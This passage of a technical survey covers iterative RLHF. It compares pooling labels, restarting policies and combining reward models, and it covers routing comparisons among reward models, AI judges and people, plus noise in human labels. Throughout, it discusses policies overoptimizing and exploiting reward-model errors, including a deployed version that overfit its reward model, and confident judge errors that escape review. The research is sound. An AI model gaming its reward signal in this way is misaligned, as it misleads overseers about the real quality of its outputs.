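Wolf and colleagues compared these choices in a controlled experiment. The policy had 410 million parameters, the reward models had 70 or 160 million, and the gold reward model that supplied the labels had 7 billion. In each round, the latest policy generated two responses to each of 1,000 instructions, and the gold model marked the better one. The researchers then trained a new reward model on the labels, always starting from the same pretrained checkpoint, and trained the policy against it for 6,000 steps with a very weak KL penalty. Each method ran for four rounds, with eight random seeds in all cases but one.

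| Choice | Options | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | All so far, newest only, or a fixed-size sample from all rounds | All so far worked best |
| Reward model | Newest only, average score, lowest score, or averaged parameters | Little difference at 70 million parameters, larger differences at 160 million |
| Starting policy | Original, latest, or a blend | Original was the most robust |

With only one round of labels, the gold score collapsed once the policy had moved more than about 200 nats from the original, and it ended below zero. Best-of-60,000 sampling moves the policy only 10 nats, although reinforcement learning needs more KL for the same amount of optimization. After four rounds, policies that restarted from the original kept positive gold scores even at large distances, regardless of which labels their reward models were trained on. Pooling all labels helped most clearly between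 50 and 200 nats.

Much of that advantage probably came from having more labels. By the fourth round, the pooled reward model had learned from 4,000 comparisons and the newest-only one from 1,000. The sampling method also used 1,000, drawn from all four rounds, and did only slightly better than newest-only training, so covering the older regions helped only a little. Even that small difference is uncertain, because the newest-only method was run with four seeds instead of eight.

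The scale of the experiment may also have favoured pooling. Gao and colleagues found that reward models did little better than chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. If a similar threshold applied here, pooling took the reward model past it, while a laboratory that collects 50,000 labels per round would be well above it without pooling.

Wolf and colleagues also tried keeping the old reward models. Averaging the models' scores, or using the lowest score, requires running every model on every response, while averaging their parameters produces a single model to run. With 70 million parameters, averaging either the scores or the parameters gave no significant overall gain over using the newest model alone. With 160 million, both ways of combining scores improved substantially and came close to pooling by the fourth round, but pooling with a restart remained the most reliable combination.

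A developer can also update an existing reward model instead of training a new one. In *Uncertainty and Influence Aware Reward Model Refinement for Reinforcement Learning*, Sun, Guo and colleagues (2025) kept the responses that a policy generated during training. They selected the half on which an ensemble of reward models disagreed most, then the half of those with the greatest estimated influence on the policy. GPT-4 scored this quarter from 1 to 5, and the researchers converted the scores to each reward model's own scale, so that a 5 became a score near the top of its range. They then adjusted the ensemble to match these scores and retrained the policy, which outperformed existing methods. This saves labels, but the adjustment uses only the new scores, so nothing directly prevents the ensemble from forgetting older comparisons.

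In Wolf and colleagues' experiment, the gap between the reward model's score and the gold score shrank every round, but by less each time. Some slowing would be expected anyway, because in Gao and colleagues' formula the gain grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds. After four rounds, every method still showed some overoptimization.

The average scores also did not show all of the remaining error. Wolf and colleagues rescaled the two models' scores to the same mean and spread, then measured how much their distributions differed. In every round, the difference grew again when the policy moved far enough, and it grew fastest in the first round. This measure can still miss errors, because two models can produce the same distribution of scores while giving the high scores to different responses.

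### Restarting or continuing

Policies that continued from the previous round did much worse. They overoptimized in the first round and again in the second, and their average gold score never rose above zero in the third or fourth. Policies that restarted from the original improved every round, with reward models trained on labels sampled in the same way, so the sampling method can't explain the failure.

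Wolf and colleagues attribute the benefit of restarting the policy to a loss of variety in its responses during earlier training. Suppose training against a faulty reward model has cut the frequency of a good style of answer from 1 in 100 to 1 in a million. A corrected reward model would give that style a high score, but the policy almost never produces it, so training has almost nothing to reinforce. Restarting the policy brings the frequency back to 1 in 100.

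A restart discards what the policy learned from both the reward model's errors and its correct scores. The labels are kept, so the policy can relearn the useful part, but this takes more compute. Restarting also limits how far training can take the policy, because every round begins from the same starting point.

Wolf and colleagues tried a compromise that starts each round from a weighted average of the parameters at the beginning and end of the previous round. Performance improved steadily on average, and more with the larger reward model, but the method couldn't recover the runs that had overoptimized most severely.

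These results don't mean that a developer should always restart. The long training runs and weak KL penalty pushed policies well past their best point, so the ones that continued began each round already damaged. Ackermann and colleagues got better summaries by continuing from the current policy at each stage, and Asghari and colleagues did well with continuous online updating. Continuing seems reasonable if people clearly prefer the current policy to the previous one and its responses are still varied. If the policy has overoptimized, restarting is safer than relying on a better reward model to repair it.

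Another compromise is to restart the policy but keep its best outputs. *RLoop* (2025) applies a version of this to reinforcement learning on problems with a measurable success rate. In one run, the reward on training problems rose for more than 700 steps, while accuracy on unfamiliar problems stagnated or fell from about step 140. Instead of continuing from the overtrained policy, RLoop uses the best outputs from each round to build a new starting policy for the next.

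### Can retraining reinforce the errors?

The policy determines which responses people label, and so influences the next reward model. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, argue that ordinary training ignores this influence, and that retraining can then reinforce the errors that the policy exploits. They add a correction to the reward. In its simplest form, the policy maximizes

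r(y) − γ(r(y) − U(y))G(y),

where r(y) is the reward model's score for response y, U(y) its true value, G(y) a measure of how strongly training on y would change its score, and γ the strength of the correction. If a response has a score of 8, a true value of 5 and a γG of 0.5, it counts as 6.5. Since U is unknown in practice, a second version estimates the error from how the last retraining changed the reward model's predictions. If a response's score fell, the method treats the response as still overrated.

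In one simulation, the policy searched for a single sharp peak among designs with ten coordinates. Standard training moved towards the peak and then drifted away, while training with the correction, calculated from the true values, reached it. The failure was especially likely when the reward model was too small to represent the true values, as in the example with the straight line. A larger reward model improved standard training substantially. The simulation added five evaluations per iteration and kept only the 50 most recent, so the reward model trained only on the last ten iterations, which is closer to newest-only training than to pooling.

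Gauthier and colleagues then trained a 1-billion-parameter language model and tested it on 817 questions about common misconceptions. One version calculated the reward model's error from the preferences of a simulated human judge. A separate automated evaluator preferred this version to standard training on 440 questions and preferred standard training on 256. But this version used extra judgements, because it consulted the simulated judge about candidate responses while choosing between them. The version that estimated the error from the last retraining had a small advantage over standard training, with 242 wins, 201 losses and 374 ties. Neither comparison included a policy whose reward model was never retrained, so the test doesn't show that retraining itself did any harm.

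Wolf and colleagues call a reward model *performatively stable* if retraining it on responses from the policy it produced would leave it unchanged. A theorem guarantees that repeated retraining converges steadily to such a model under certain conditions, one of which is that a small change in the reward model causes only a small change in the policy's responses. Optimization generally violates this condition. If two styles of answer have rewards of 1.00 and 1.01, a policy with no KL penalty will use only the second, and a correction of 0.02 can make it switch entirely to the first. Stability also doesn't guarantee quality, because a stable reward model could be right about everything the policy writes but wrong about better answers it never writes.

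### How laboratories have handled repeated labelling

A gold model judges the same pair the same way in every round, so its old and new labels never conflict. People's standards and instructions can change between rounds, so pooled human labels may contradict each other. In Wolf and colleagues' experiment, the gold model also graded the final policies, so any response that fooled it counted as an improvement. A policy with 410 million parameters may fail to find reward model errors that a much larger policy could exploit, although a larger reward model may make fewer errors. The experiment therefore can't establish how many rounds remain worthwhile with a large model and human judges. Laboratories have worked at that scale but have published few controlled comparisons.

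*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes an early version of this process at Anthropic. The researchers updated their models roughly every week. They mixed new comparisons with the old ones, trained new reward models on the mixture, and trained new policies instead of continuing with the previous ones. Because reinforcement learning makes responses less varied, they collected labels from several versions of the policy at once.

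They also ran a controlled test with 52-billion-parameter models. One policy used a reward model trained on about 44,000 comparisons of responses from early models. The other used the same number, split equally among responses from early models, responses selected by a reward model, and responses from policies trained in later rounds. People clearly preferred the second policy, so adding newer labels helped more than adding the same number of old ones. This complements Wolf and colleagues' sampling test, which compared a mixture with new labels alone.

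Even a reward model trained on all the data was less accurate on newer responses. It agreed with people in 74% of comparisons between responses from early models, 70% between responses selected by a reward model, and 67% between responses from later policies. Bai and colleagues think this is because better responses are harder to tell apart. Lower accuracy in later rounds therefore may not mean that the retraining failed.

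Meta followed a similar approach for *Llama 2* (2023), collecting more than a million comparisons in weekly batches. It trained its helpfulness reward model on all of its helpfulness labels, mixed with other data, but at first it trained each new policy only on the previous version's highest-scoring responses. The third version improved overall but got worse at writing rhyming poems. Meta then added the best responses from all earlier versions and reported, without giving figures, that this fixed the problem.

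In each of the six rounds described in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta trained the reward model on all the preference data available, but trained the policy with DPO on only the latest batches. A likely reason is that a reward model has to recognize every kind of bad response, while DPO gains little from pairs of responses that the current policy would no longer produce.

A more recent report from Meta gives unusually detailed figures on pooling. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe 15 versions of a model for AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. They trained successive reward models on all the labels collected up to each date, then measured how often each one agreed with annotators on individual batches:

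| Labels up to | September batch | October batch | November batch | December batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 September 2024 | 72.5% | 57.2% | 55.8% | 57.5% |
| 18 October 2024 | 71.5% | 72.1% | 55.7% | 55.5% |
| 18 November 2024 | 73.2% | 74.3% | 72.5% | 61.9% |
| 29 December 2024 | 74.2% | 73.5% | 75.4% | 74.2% |

The reward model's accuracy on future batches was between 55% and 62%, not far above chance. After a batch was added to the training data, accuracy on that batch rose above 72%, with almost no loss on earlier ones. Part of the rise may come from similarities between training and test pairs in the same batch. Nie and colleagues say the old and new labels didn't conflict because they kept the annotation guidelines as consistent as possible.

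The newest data also mattered for training the policy. In a test with real users, Nie and colleagues trained the same starting model on prompts from conversations with either the latest version or earlier ones. Using the latest prompts increased how much active users engaged by 10.6% and how widely people engaged by 1.6%. These figures measure use of the product, not whether people would judge the answers to be good after careful thought.

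Seven of the eight versions deployed after the public launch increased engagement, but version 12 overfitted its reward model. Its reward-model win rate over the previous version reached 70.7% on users' conversations and fell to 43.7% on internal ones, while engagement among active users dropped by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues say they start training from the original Llama 3.1 checkpoint, so the next version didn't have to inherit version 12's parameters. The following three versions did better. The team now keeps the reward-model win rate below 65% and aims for about 60%. This works like a trust region with a fixed radius, although one failure in eight deployments isn't enough evidence to set the limit precisely.

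## Dividing judgements among a reward model, an AI judge and people

Besides a reward model or a person, a developer can use a large language model as an *AI judge* to compare two responses. It often writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. An AI judge is far more expensive per comparison than a reward model, which gives its score in a single pass, but far cheaper than two minutes of a person's time. Liu and colleagues cite results in which AI feedback matched human feedback on summaries and dialogue. They also warn that a biased or overconfident AI judge can distort the objective the policy learns from.

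### Cheap and costly simulations

Engineers have long had evaluations at several prices. A coarse CFD run divides the air into a few large cells and might finish in one hour, while a fine run with many small cells takes ten. *Multi-fidelity optimization* combines the two, often with a model such as

f_costly(x) = ρ × f_cheap(x) + δ(x),

where ρ is a constant and δ(x) is the remaining difference, which the engineer estimates from designs that have gone through both simulations. Bias alone does no harm. If the coarse simulation always reads two points too high, the engineer subtracts two. The cheap simulation loses its value when δ changes unpredictably from one design to the next.

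A cost-aware infill criterion divides the expected benefit of an evaluation by its price. Take design B from the earlier example, with a predicted score of 9.5 and a standard deviation of 1.5, when the best alternative has a predicted score of 10.2. By the knowledge gradient, an exact simulation of B is worth 0.31. A coarse simulation is worth less, and how much less depends on its correlation with the true score:

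| Simulation of B | Correlation with true score | Expected benefit | Hours | Benefit per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine | 1 | 0.31 | 10 | 0.03 |
| Coarse, predictable errors | 0.8 | 0.21 | 1 | 0.21 |
| Coarse, unpredictable errors | 0.3 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 |

The coarse simulation is the best value at a correlation of 0.8 and the worst at 0.3, although its price is the same. Running it a second time adds no information because it repeats the same error. At 0.8, it leaves B with a standard deviation of 0.9, which only the fine simulation can reduce.

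*Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026) derives an optimal rule for buying human preferences to rank language models on a budget. The rule has the cost of a comparison in the denominator, so it buys fewer comparisons that need an expensive expert. A higher price does not guarantee smaller errors, though. *Budgeted Multi-Source Counterfactual Annotation for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) compared four AI annotators and found that the most expensive one offered no advantage in quality.

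### How often to pay for the better judge

*Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2025) works out when a cheap judge is worth using. The aim is to estimate an average human rating, such as a policy's win rate. The cheap judge gives every case a rating G, and people give a rating H to a random share p of the cases. Each case then counts as G, plus a correction of (H − G)/p if a person rated it. Dividing by p makes the corrections account for the cases that people didn't rate, so the estimate is right on average however biased the cheap judge is.

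If c_g is the price of a cheap rating and c_h the price of a human one, the best share is

p = √( (c_g / c_h) × MSE / (Var(H) − MSE) ),

where MSE is the average of (H − G)². If MSE is more than c_h/(c_h + c_g) of the variance of H, the cheap judge isn't worth its price and people should rate everything.

Suppose people prefer each of two policies half the time, so that Var(H) is 0.25, and an AI judge gives plain verdicts at 1% of the human price. The formulas then give:

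| AI judge agrees with people | Share that people should rate | Total cost for the same precision, compared with people alone |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | All | 100% |
| 80% | 20% | 88% |
| 90% | 8% | 50% |
| 95% | 5% | 29% |

A judge who is right three times in four is useless, even at a hundredth of the price, when the calculation treats each verdict as certain. If the developer replaces the verdicts with calibrated probabilities of 75% and 25%, MSE falls from 0.25 to 0.19 and the total cost falls to 84% of the cost of using only human judges. Angelopoulos and colleagues calibrate their cheap judge for this purpose.

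A more flexible version sends difficult cases to people more often. The chance of a human rating grows with the square root of the cheap judge's expected squared error on that case, up to a threshold beyond which people rate every case. To estimate GPT-4's win rate over Claude 2.1 to a fixed precision, this version needed about 40% of the budget that the costly judge alone would have needed. In that test, the majority of ten verdicts from a Gemini model served as the costly judge. On a question-answering dataset with real human ratings, varying the chance by case was little better than sending people a fixed share of cases. Perfect knowledge of the cheap judge's errors would often have saved much more, so poor estimates of those errors limited the savings.

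*Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) reaches a similar rule for two model judges, one about 16 times cheaper than the other. The optimum was to use the costlier judge on about 17% of cases. The experiment used it on only 5% and still ranked systems with 94% accuracy, at a fourteenth of the full cost.

These formulas minimize the error of an average. Training a policy is harder, because a correction to the average doesn't identify which of the policy's responses the cheap judge overrated.

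### When seeing a reward has a price

*Active Reinforcement Learning* (Krueger, Evans and colleagues, 2020), first presented at a 2016 workshop, makes the price of feedback part of the training problem. The agent earns a reward for every action but sees it only if it pays a fee, c. It should maximize total reward minus total fees, so it should pay only when the information is worth more than c. It therefore doesn't need to learn every reward. For example, every game of chess starts from the same position, so knowing the reward for that position can't improve any decision.

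The value of information is hard to calculate because one observation is rarely enough to change a decision. Suppose option A is known to succeed 60% of the time, and B has succeeded in five of ten trials. Starting from a uniform prior, B's estimated success rate is 50%. One more success would raise it to 54%, which is still below A's rate, so a greedy calculation would give the next observation zero value and testing would stop. But four successes in a row would raise the estimate to 62.5%, and B's true success rate may be higher than A's.

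Krueger and colleagues therefore estimate how many observations, m, it would take to change the decision. The agent pays only if c × m is less than a constant times the loss it expects from committing now. In tests with fees of 2 and 50, this rule never quite beat the best alternative, but it performed more consistently across the two fees. For tasks with many steps, they set the number of times to look at a reward to

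N = k × E × VOI / c,

where E is the number of episodes left, VOI the value of knowing the reward for one episode, and k a constant for eagerness. If the knowledge is worth 0.02 per episode, 1,000 episodes remain, the fee is 2 and k is 1, the agent should pay ten times.

Tucker, Biddulph and colleagues (2023), in *Bandits with Costly Reward Observations*, connect this problem explicitly to scalable oversight. Suppose that after n labels, the average loss per decision is K/√n. Over T decisions, the total cost is cn + TK/√n, which is smallest when

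n = (TK / 2c)^(2/3).

With a million decisions, K = 1 and a price of 0.5 per label, this gives 10,000 labels. If the price rises eightfold, the developer buys 2,500 labels, a quarter as many, and spends twice as much on them. Tucker and colleagues prove that in the worst case no method's total cost can grow more slowly than c^(1/3) × T^(2/3).

To use either formula, a developer has to express the cost of a label in units of reward, and it's hard to say how much policy quality an hour of reading is worth. Under the theory, the agent should request labels for a while and then stop for good, at least when the options stay fixed. Once it stops, it learns nothing new, and information can only become less valuable as fewer decisions remain. But a language model in training keeps producing new kinds of response, so a developer who stops for good will miss new errors. *Actively Learning Costly Reward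 Functions for Reinforcement Learning* addresses this problem in tasks such as designing molecules, where each reward requires a slow simulation or an experiment. It uses a neural network to supply the rewards and active learning to keep updating the network as the agent's behaviour changes.

### Sending uncertain pairs to a stronger AI judge

Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, divided the work between a reward model and an AI judge while training a policy. Their reward model takes both responses as input and predicts the difference in reward. This avoids a problem with ensembles of models that score single responses. Because only differences in reward matter, two such models might agree on every preference but give very different scores, which would make the ensemble look uncertain.

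The predicted difference is g/u, where g comes from the last layer of the network and

u = √(1 + λφᵀΣφ).

Here φ is a list of features of the pair, λ is a constant, and Σ is the inverse of nearly the same information matrix that D-optimal design uses. The value of u is close to 1 for pairs similar to the training data and grows as pairs become less similar. If g is 2, the model predicts an 88% chance that the better response is preferred when u is 1, and 81% when u is 1.4. Pairs with u above a threshold go to the judge. A predicted tie between two familiar responses has a g near zero but a low u, so it stays with the reward model.

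The reward model had 8 billion parameters and learned from 6,766 human comparisons. The judge was DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model that reasons at length. Xu, Lu and colleagues first tested the two together on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 pairs with known answers, and compared the results with those from sending the same number of randomly chosen pairs to the judge.

| Calls to the judge | Accuracy, uncertain pairs sent | Accuracy, random pairs sent | Points gained per 100 extra calls, uncertain pairs |
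|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 87.3% | 87.3% | |
| 58 | 88.0% | 87.2% | 1.2 |
| 274 | 89.2% | 87.5% | 0.56 |
| 719 | 90.6% | 88.2% | 0.31 |
| 1,270 | 91.6% | 89.1% | 0.18 |
| 2,985 | 92.3% | 92.3% | 0.04 |

The gain per call falls quickly. The first 58 calls each add, on average, more than six times as much as the calls between 719 and 1,270, and sending the remaining 1,715 pairs adds only 0.7 points.

On RM-Bench, which has 11,943 comparisons designed so that style misleads the reward model, the return hardly fell at all over the tested range:

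| Calls to the judge | Accuracy, uncertain pairs sent | Accuracy, random pairs sent | Points gained per 100 extra calls, uncertain pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68.0% | 68.0% | |
| 242 | 68.7% | 68.5% | 0.29 |
| 1,285 | 71.6% | 70.0% | 0.28 |
| 3,188 | 76.6% | 73.5% | 0.26 |
| 5,270 | 81.9% | 77.1% | 0.25 |
| 11,943 | 88.1% | 88.1% | 0.09 |

This is probably because the reward model was weak on so many of these pairs. It was 54% accurate on questions about code, compared with 88% for the judge, so sending almost any pair to the judge could help. A routing rate that works on one task may therefore not suit another.

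Counting calls also overstates the saving a little, because uncertain pairs took the judge longer. With 719 calls on RewardBench, the whole evaluation took 540 seconds for uncertain pairs and 361 for random ones. The reward model accounted for about 107 seconds of each total. Choosing uncertain pairs still took less time to reach similar accuracy. Sending 274 uncertain pairs took 245 seconds and reached 89.2%, while sending 1,270 random pairs took 541 seconds and reached 89.1%. People probably also need longer for hard pairs, so a 90% cut in human labels may save less than 90% of the labour.

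The gains were smaller when the researchers trained policies. They used about 20,000 prompts with four responses each, and the judge's verdicts went straight into the policy's training signal. Three benchmarks, all scored by AI judges, measured the results:

| Pairs sent to the judge | Arena-Hard win rate | AlpacaEval win rate, corrected for length | MT-Bench score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.1% | 25.4% | 7.65 |
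| 7,668 uncertain | 28.9% | 26.3% | 7.65 |
| 10,522 uncertain | 28.9% | 26.3% | 7.63 |
| 21,363 uncertain | 29.8% | 26.5% | 7.71 |
| 7,523 random | 26.5% | 25.7% | 7.71 |
| 10,854 random | 27.7% | 25.1% | 7.41 |
| 20,474 random | 28.5% | 26.0% | 7.45 |

Sending the AI judge uncertain pairs beat sending it random pairs in eight of the nine comparisons, but even 21,363 calls improved the Arena-Hard win rate by only 1.7 points. Xu, Lu and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, sending the most uncertain pairs to people instead and also using the answers to help retrain the reward model. At two minutes per pair, 21,363 comparisons would take a person about 700 hours. Training couldn't be paused for each answer, so people would have to label the pairs in batches between stretches of training.

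### Choosing between AI labels and human labels

Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, start with AI labels for a whole dataset and use human labels to repair them. The procedure repeats these steps:

1. Train a reward model on the current labels.
2. Rank all pairs by how strongly the reward model agrees with their labels.
3. Reverse the labels it disagrees with most strongly, and have people label a batch of pairs where its disagreement is weaker.
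4. Build the next training set from the human labels, repeated four times, and the AI labels it agrees with most.

A reward model can help find mistakes in the labels it was trained on, because it mostly learns patterns that hold across many labels, and an isolated mistake doesn't fit those patterns.

With GPT-4o as the AI labeller, human labels for 6% of a dataset of conversations raised the reward model's accuracy from GPT-4o's own 74.7% to 89.6%. For summaries of Reddit posts, 7% raised it from 78.8% to 88.0%. The gain in accuracy per human label was 15.9 times as large as with randomly chosen pairs on the conversations, and 5.3 times as large on the summaries. Policies trained by DPO on the repaired labels beat those trained on human labels alone:

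| Labels used for DPO | Win rate, conversations | Win rate, summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o and random human labels | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| GPT-4o and targeted human labels | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| Human labels only | 55.7% | 60.2% |

Human labels did little good without two other steps, repeating those labels and removing doubtful AI labels. In a test that used a weaker AI labeller on the conversations, five rounds with both steps raised accuracy from 75.0% to 87.7%. The same amount of human labelling without them raised it only to 75.8%.

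The saving would probably be smaller with real people. The "human" labels came from existing datasets, and before the experiment the researchers trained a reward model on all the original labels and reversed those that differed from its predictions, 25% for the conversations and 20% for the summaries. They did this because human mistakes look much like the difficult pairs the method is designed to find. But this made the labels used as the truth unusually easy for a reward model to learn, and preparing them required the full set of human labels.

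Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, choose the route by comparing the cheap labeller with other models. A 4-billion-parameter model predicts which of two responses a particular user would prefer, and three larger models make the same prediction. If the small model gives the first response a probability p, and the larger ones give it an average of q, the small model's expected squared error is

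s = q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p².

| Small model, p | Larger models, q | Expected error, s |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.72 |

The formula favours the bottom row, where the small model is confident but the larger models disagree with it. A rule based on the small model's uncertainty would instead choose the top row, where that model predicts a tie. The full method also gives extra weight to users whose preferences are poorly represented by the AI labels and to any group the developer wants to prioritize.

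Policies trained with true labels for 20% of the comparisons achieved 75% to 86% of the average improvement that true labels for every comparison would have brought. When the small model's own uncertainty determined which comparisons got true labels, the figure was 40% to 49%. Thirteen people also ranked responses from four policies, and the policy trained with the first method had about the same average rank as the one trained entirely on true labels. But the users and their preferences were synthetic, and may have been easier to predict than real people for the large models that estimated the errors.

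### Buying correct answers during training

For mathematics problems, a program can check a response against a reference answer, an approach called *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*. Somebody has to supply the reference answers. To avoid this, researchers can sample eight responses to each problem and treat the most common answer as correct. In *When Self-Belief Misleads*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) found that policies trained this way improved at first and then collapsed. The majority answers became less accurate before the collapse, because training on wrong answers made those answers more common. When they excluded problems whose majority answer was wrong, training stayed stable.

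They measured the harm from a wrong majority as the distance between the training signal it produces and the correct one. With eight responses, this distance has simple values in a few cases:

| Majority answer | Other responses | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Any | 0 |
| Wrong, five responses | All wrong | 2.8 |
| Wrong, five responses | Two correct, one wrong | 5.3 |
| Wrong, five responses | Three correct | 5.7 |

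In the last row, the wrong majority reverses every reward. A reference answer helps most there, because the policy already produces correct responses that training would otherwise suppress. If all eight responses are wrong, a reference answer prevents harm, but there is no correct response to reinforce.

Nobody can calculate the distance without knowing the answer, so the method, CARE, predicts it. One small classifier estimates whether the majority is right, and the most reliable majorities, 10% to 25% of problems, serve as labels. A second classifier estimates the distance for the rest. The problems with the largest predicted distances get reference answers, up to 20% of the total, and training ignores the others. The average scores on six mathematics benchmarks were:

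| Labels | 1.7B policy | 4B policy | 8B policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority answers only | 23.2% | 32.0% | 36.5% |
| 20% reference answers, chosen at random | 22.9% | 32.2% | 35.5% |
| 20% reference answers, where responses varied most | 22.5% | 31.5% | 36.9% |
| 20% reference answers, chosen by CARE | 25.7% | 37.1% | 43.6% |
| All reference answers | 26.7% | 41.1% | 44.6% |

Much of CARE's advantage came from ignoring doubtful labels rather than from choosing which ones to buy. The other methods with a 20% budget bought reference answers for that share of the problems and kept the majority answers for the rest. They all improved when Wang and colleagues trained only on the problems with reference answers. Even a version given the true distances, which let it buy the best possible labels, scored only 39.5% with the 8-billion-parameter policy when it kept the wrong majority answers. A developer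 who can't afford to check a doubtful label may do better to discard it.

### When the cheap judge is confidently wrong

Suppose a reward model judges 10,000 pairs of answers. It has low confidence on 2,000 of them and gets 800 of those wrong, and it has high confidence on the other 8,000 and gets 400 wrong. Sending the low-confidence pairs to people removes two thirds of the errors, assuming people judge them correctly. The remaining 400 errors may do little damage if they are unrelated to each other. But if they all favour answers that cite an invented source, training makes such answers more common. Because the reward model is confident about these answers, fewer pairs then go to people, and the developer may mistake the lower labelling bill for progress.

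On the hardest pairs in RM-Bench, the reward model alone was right 44.9% of the time, worse than guessing. Sending the judge the 5,270 most uncertain pairs from the whole benchmark raised accuracy on the hardest pairs to 65.3%, but the judge reached 78.9% when it saw all of the hardest pairs. The reward model had been confident about many pairs that it got wrong and the judge would have got right, so those pairs were never sent to the judge.

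Each way of routing has its own blind spot:

| Method | What sends a case to the costly judge | Errors that stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Xu, Lu and colleagues | Distance from the reward model's training data | Wrong patterns learned from familiar pairs |
| Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues | A reward model's disagreement with the AI label | Mistakes the AI labeller makes consistently |
| Ding and colleagues | Larger models' disagreement with the small one | Mistakes all the models share |
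| Wang and colleagues | Classifiers that predict a harmful majority | Wrong majorities that look like correct ones |

A consistent mistake by the AI labeller could be especially harmful in RLTHF. If the labeller usually prefers the longer answer, the reward model will learn to do so too. The few labels that correctly favour a short answer will then look like mistakes, and the method may reverse them without human review. As a safeguard, people check a sample of the confident labels, but it is less than 0.1% of the data, or fewer than 40 pairs in a set of 40,000. If 2% of the confident labels were wrong, even a random sample of 40 would contain none of the wrong ones about 45% of the time.

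A second AI judge can't reveal an error that it shares with the reward model, just as an ensemble can't reveal an error that all its members share. If people review only the cases the judge is uncertain about, they won't see that error either.

Labelling randomly chosen cases can reveal confident errors because the selection doesn't depend on confidence. Angelopoulos and colleagues' rule gives every case some chance of reaching the costly judge. If that chance is 1% for a confident case, each error found there counts a hundred times in the estimate, which makes the estimate noisy but not biased. With a fixed threshold, a confident case has no chance of reaching the costly judge, so a larger labelling budget won't uncover confident errors unless the developer also lowers the threshold.

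## When the human judge is wrong

The routing rules in the previous section treat the costly judge's answer as the truth. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026), which calculates how many items people should review alongside an AI judge, states this assumption explicitly and doesn't address unreliable raters. Engineers also treat a simulation's results as the truth, but they can eventually test the design in a wind tunnel. The true objective for a language model is a considered judgement, and a label is only what one person chose after a minute or two.

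Two kinds of error therefore separate a reward model from the true objective. *Surrogate error* is the gap between the reward model's prediction and what people answer. *Judge error* is the gap between what people answer and what they would conclude with enough time, attention and knowledge. More labels reduce surrogate error, but their effect on judge error depends on its cause:

| Cause of judge error | Example | Effect of more labels |
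|---|---|---|
| Random noise | A judge clicks the wrong button | The errors average out |
| Fatigue | The 200th pair of the day gets only a glance | Tired judges add weak labels, while fresh ones help |
| Systematic bias | Most judges trust a confident tone | The reward model learns the bias more precisely |
| Lack of competence | No judge can follow the proof | Judges add guesses, or choose by style |

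### Repeating a label or judging a new pair

Suppose each judge is right 70% of the time, independently of the others. A majority vote of three judges is then right 78% of the time (0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3), and a majority vote of five is right 84% of the time. But with 3,000 labels, a developer can cover 3,000 pairs once, only 1,000 pairs three times, or only 600 pairs five times.

In a rough comparison, each wrong label cancels a right one, so a label with accuracy q contributes a net signal of 2q − 1. Random noise averages out over n pairs, so the squared signal-to-noise ratio grows with n(2q − 1)². That quantity is 480 for single labels, 323 for majorities of three and 272 for majorities of five. Majority voting loses information because it treats a 2–1 vote like a 3–0 vote. Training on all three labels separately avoids this loss but still covers only a third as many pairs as single labels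 do.

*Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data* (Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar, 2017) reached the same conclusion for image classifiers. It proved that labelling many examples once is better than labelling fewer repeatedly if the labellers' quality exceeds a threshold, and its experiments supported this when unlabelled examples cost almost nothing. Earlier work it cites found repeated labelling useful when labellers are poor or new examples are expensive. Generating another pair of responses with a language model costs far less than paying a person to read one, which favours labelling new pairs over relabelling old ones.

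Their method also estimates each labeller's reliability without repeated labels. It trains a model on all the labels, checks how often each person agrees with the model, gives more weight to labels from reliable people, and retrains. This quickly identifies people who click at random. However, if most labellers make the same mistake, the model learns it, and the careful minority then look unreliable.

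Engineers face a similar choice when their simulations are noisy. In an evolutionary algorithm, a design with one lucky score can remain a parent for many generations. *Analyzing Evolutionary Optimization in Noisy Environments* (2013) compares keeping that first score with *re-evaluation*, which measures the design again whenever the algorithm needs its score. The algorithm can also average K evaluations, which divides the noise's standard deviation by √K if the noise has finite variance (*Theoretical Analysis of Explicit Averaging and Novel Sign Averaging in Comparison-Based Search*, 2024).

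Alternatively, an optimiser can spread its evaluations over a larger population of candidates. *Confidence-based Ranking with Adaptive Sampling for Noisy Black-Box Optimisation* (2026) gives the example of 1,024 evaluations per iteration, which can cover 1,024 candidates once each or four candidates 256 times each. Some theory favours the larger population, especially on simple bowl-shaped functions, but the paper expresses doubt that this works as a general rule.

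Repeating an evaluation more times isn't always safer. Qian, Bian and colleagues (2018) proved in *Analysis of Noisy Evolutionary Optimization When Sampling Fails* that, on one test problem, increasing the number of evaluations per solution first cuts the running time from exponential to polynomial, then makes it exponential again. *Principled Design of Expected Improvement for Continuous Simulation Optimization* (2026) compared four schedules for repeating simulations, and the one in which the number of repetitions grew with the logarithm of the budget performed best on average.

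Some of the reasons engineers repeat simulations don't apply to reward models. In *Replication or exploration?*, Binois, Huang and colleagues (2017) repeat an old design or try a new one depending on which would reduce the surrogate model's average error the most. They point out that repeats also save computation, because the time to fit a Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of distinct designs, however often each is run. Fitting 100 designs run ten times each therefore takes about 1,000 times less computation than fitting 1,000 designs run once each. Reward models don't have this cubic growth, and they already average out noise across similar pairs. Repeated labels are more useful for measuring how much people disagree, or when a single verdict has important consequences.

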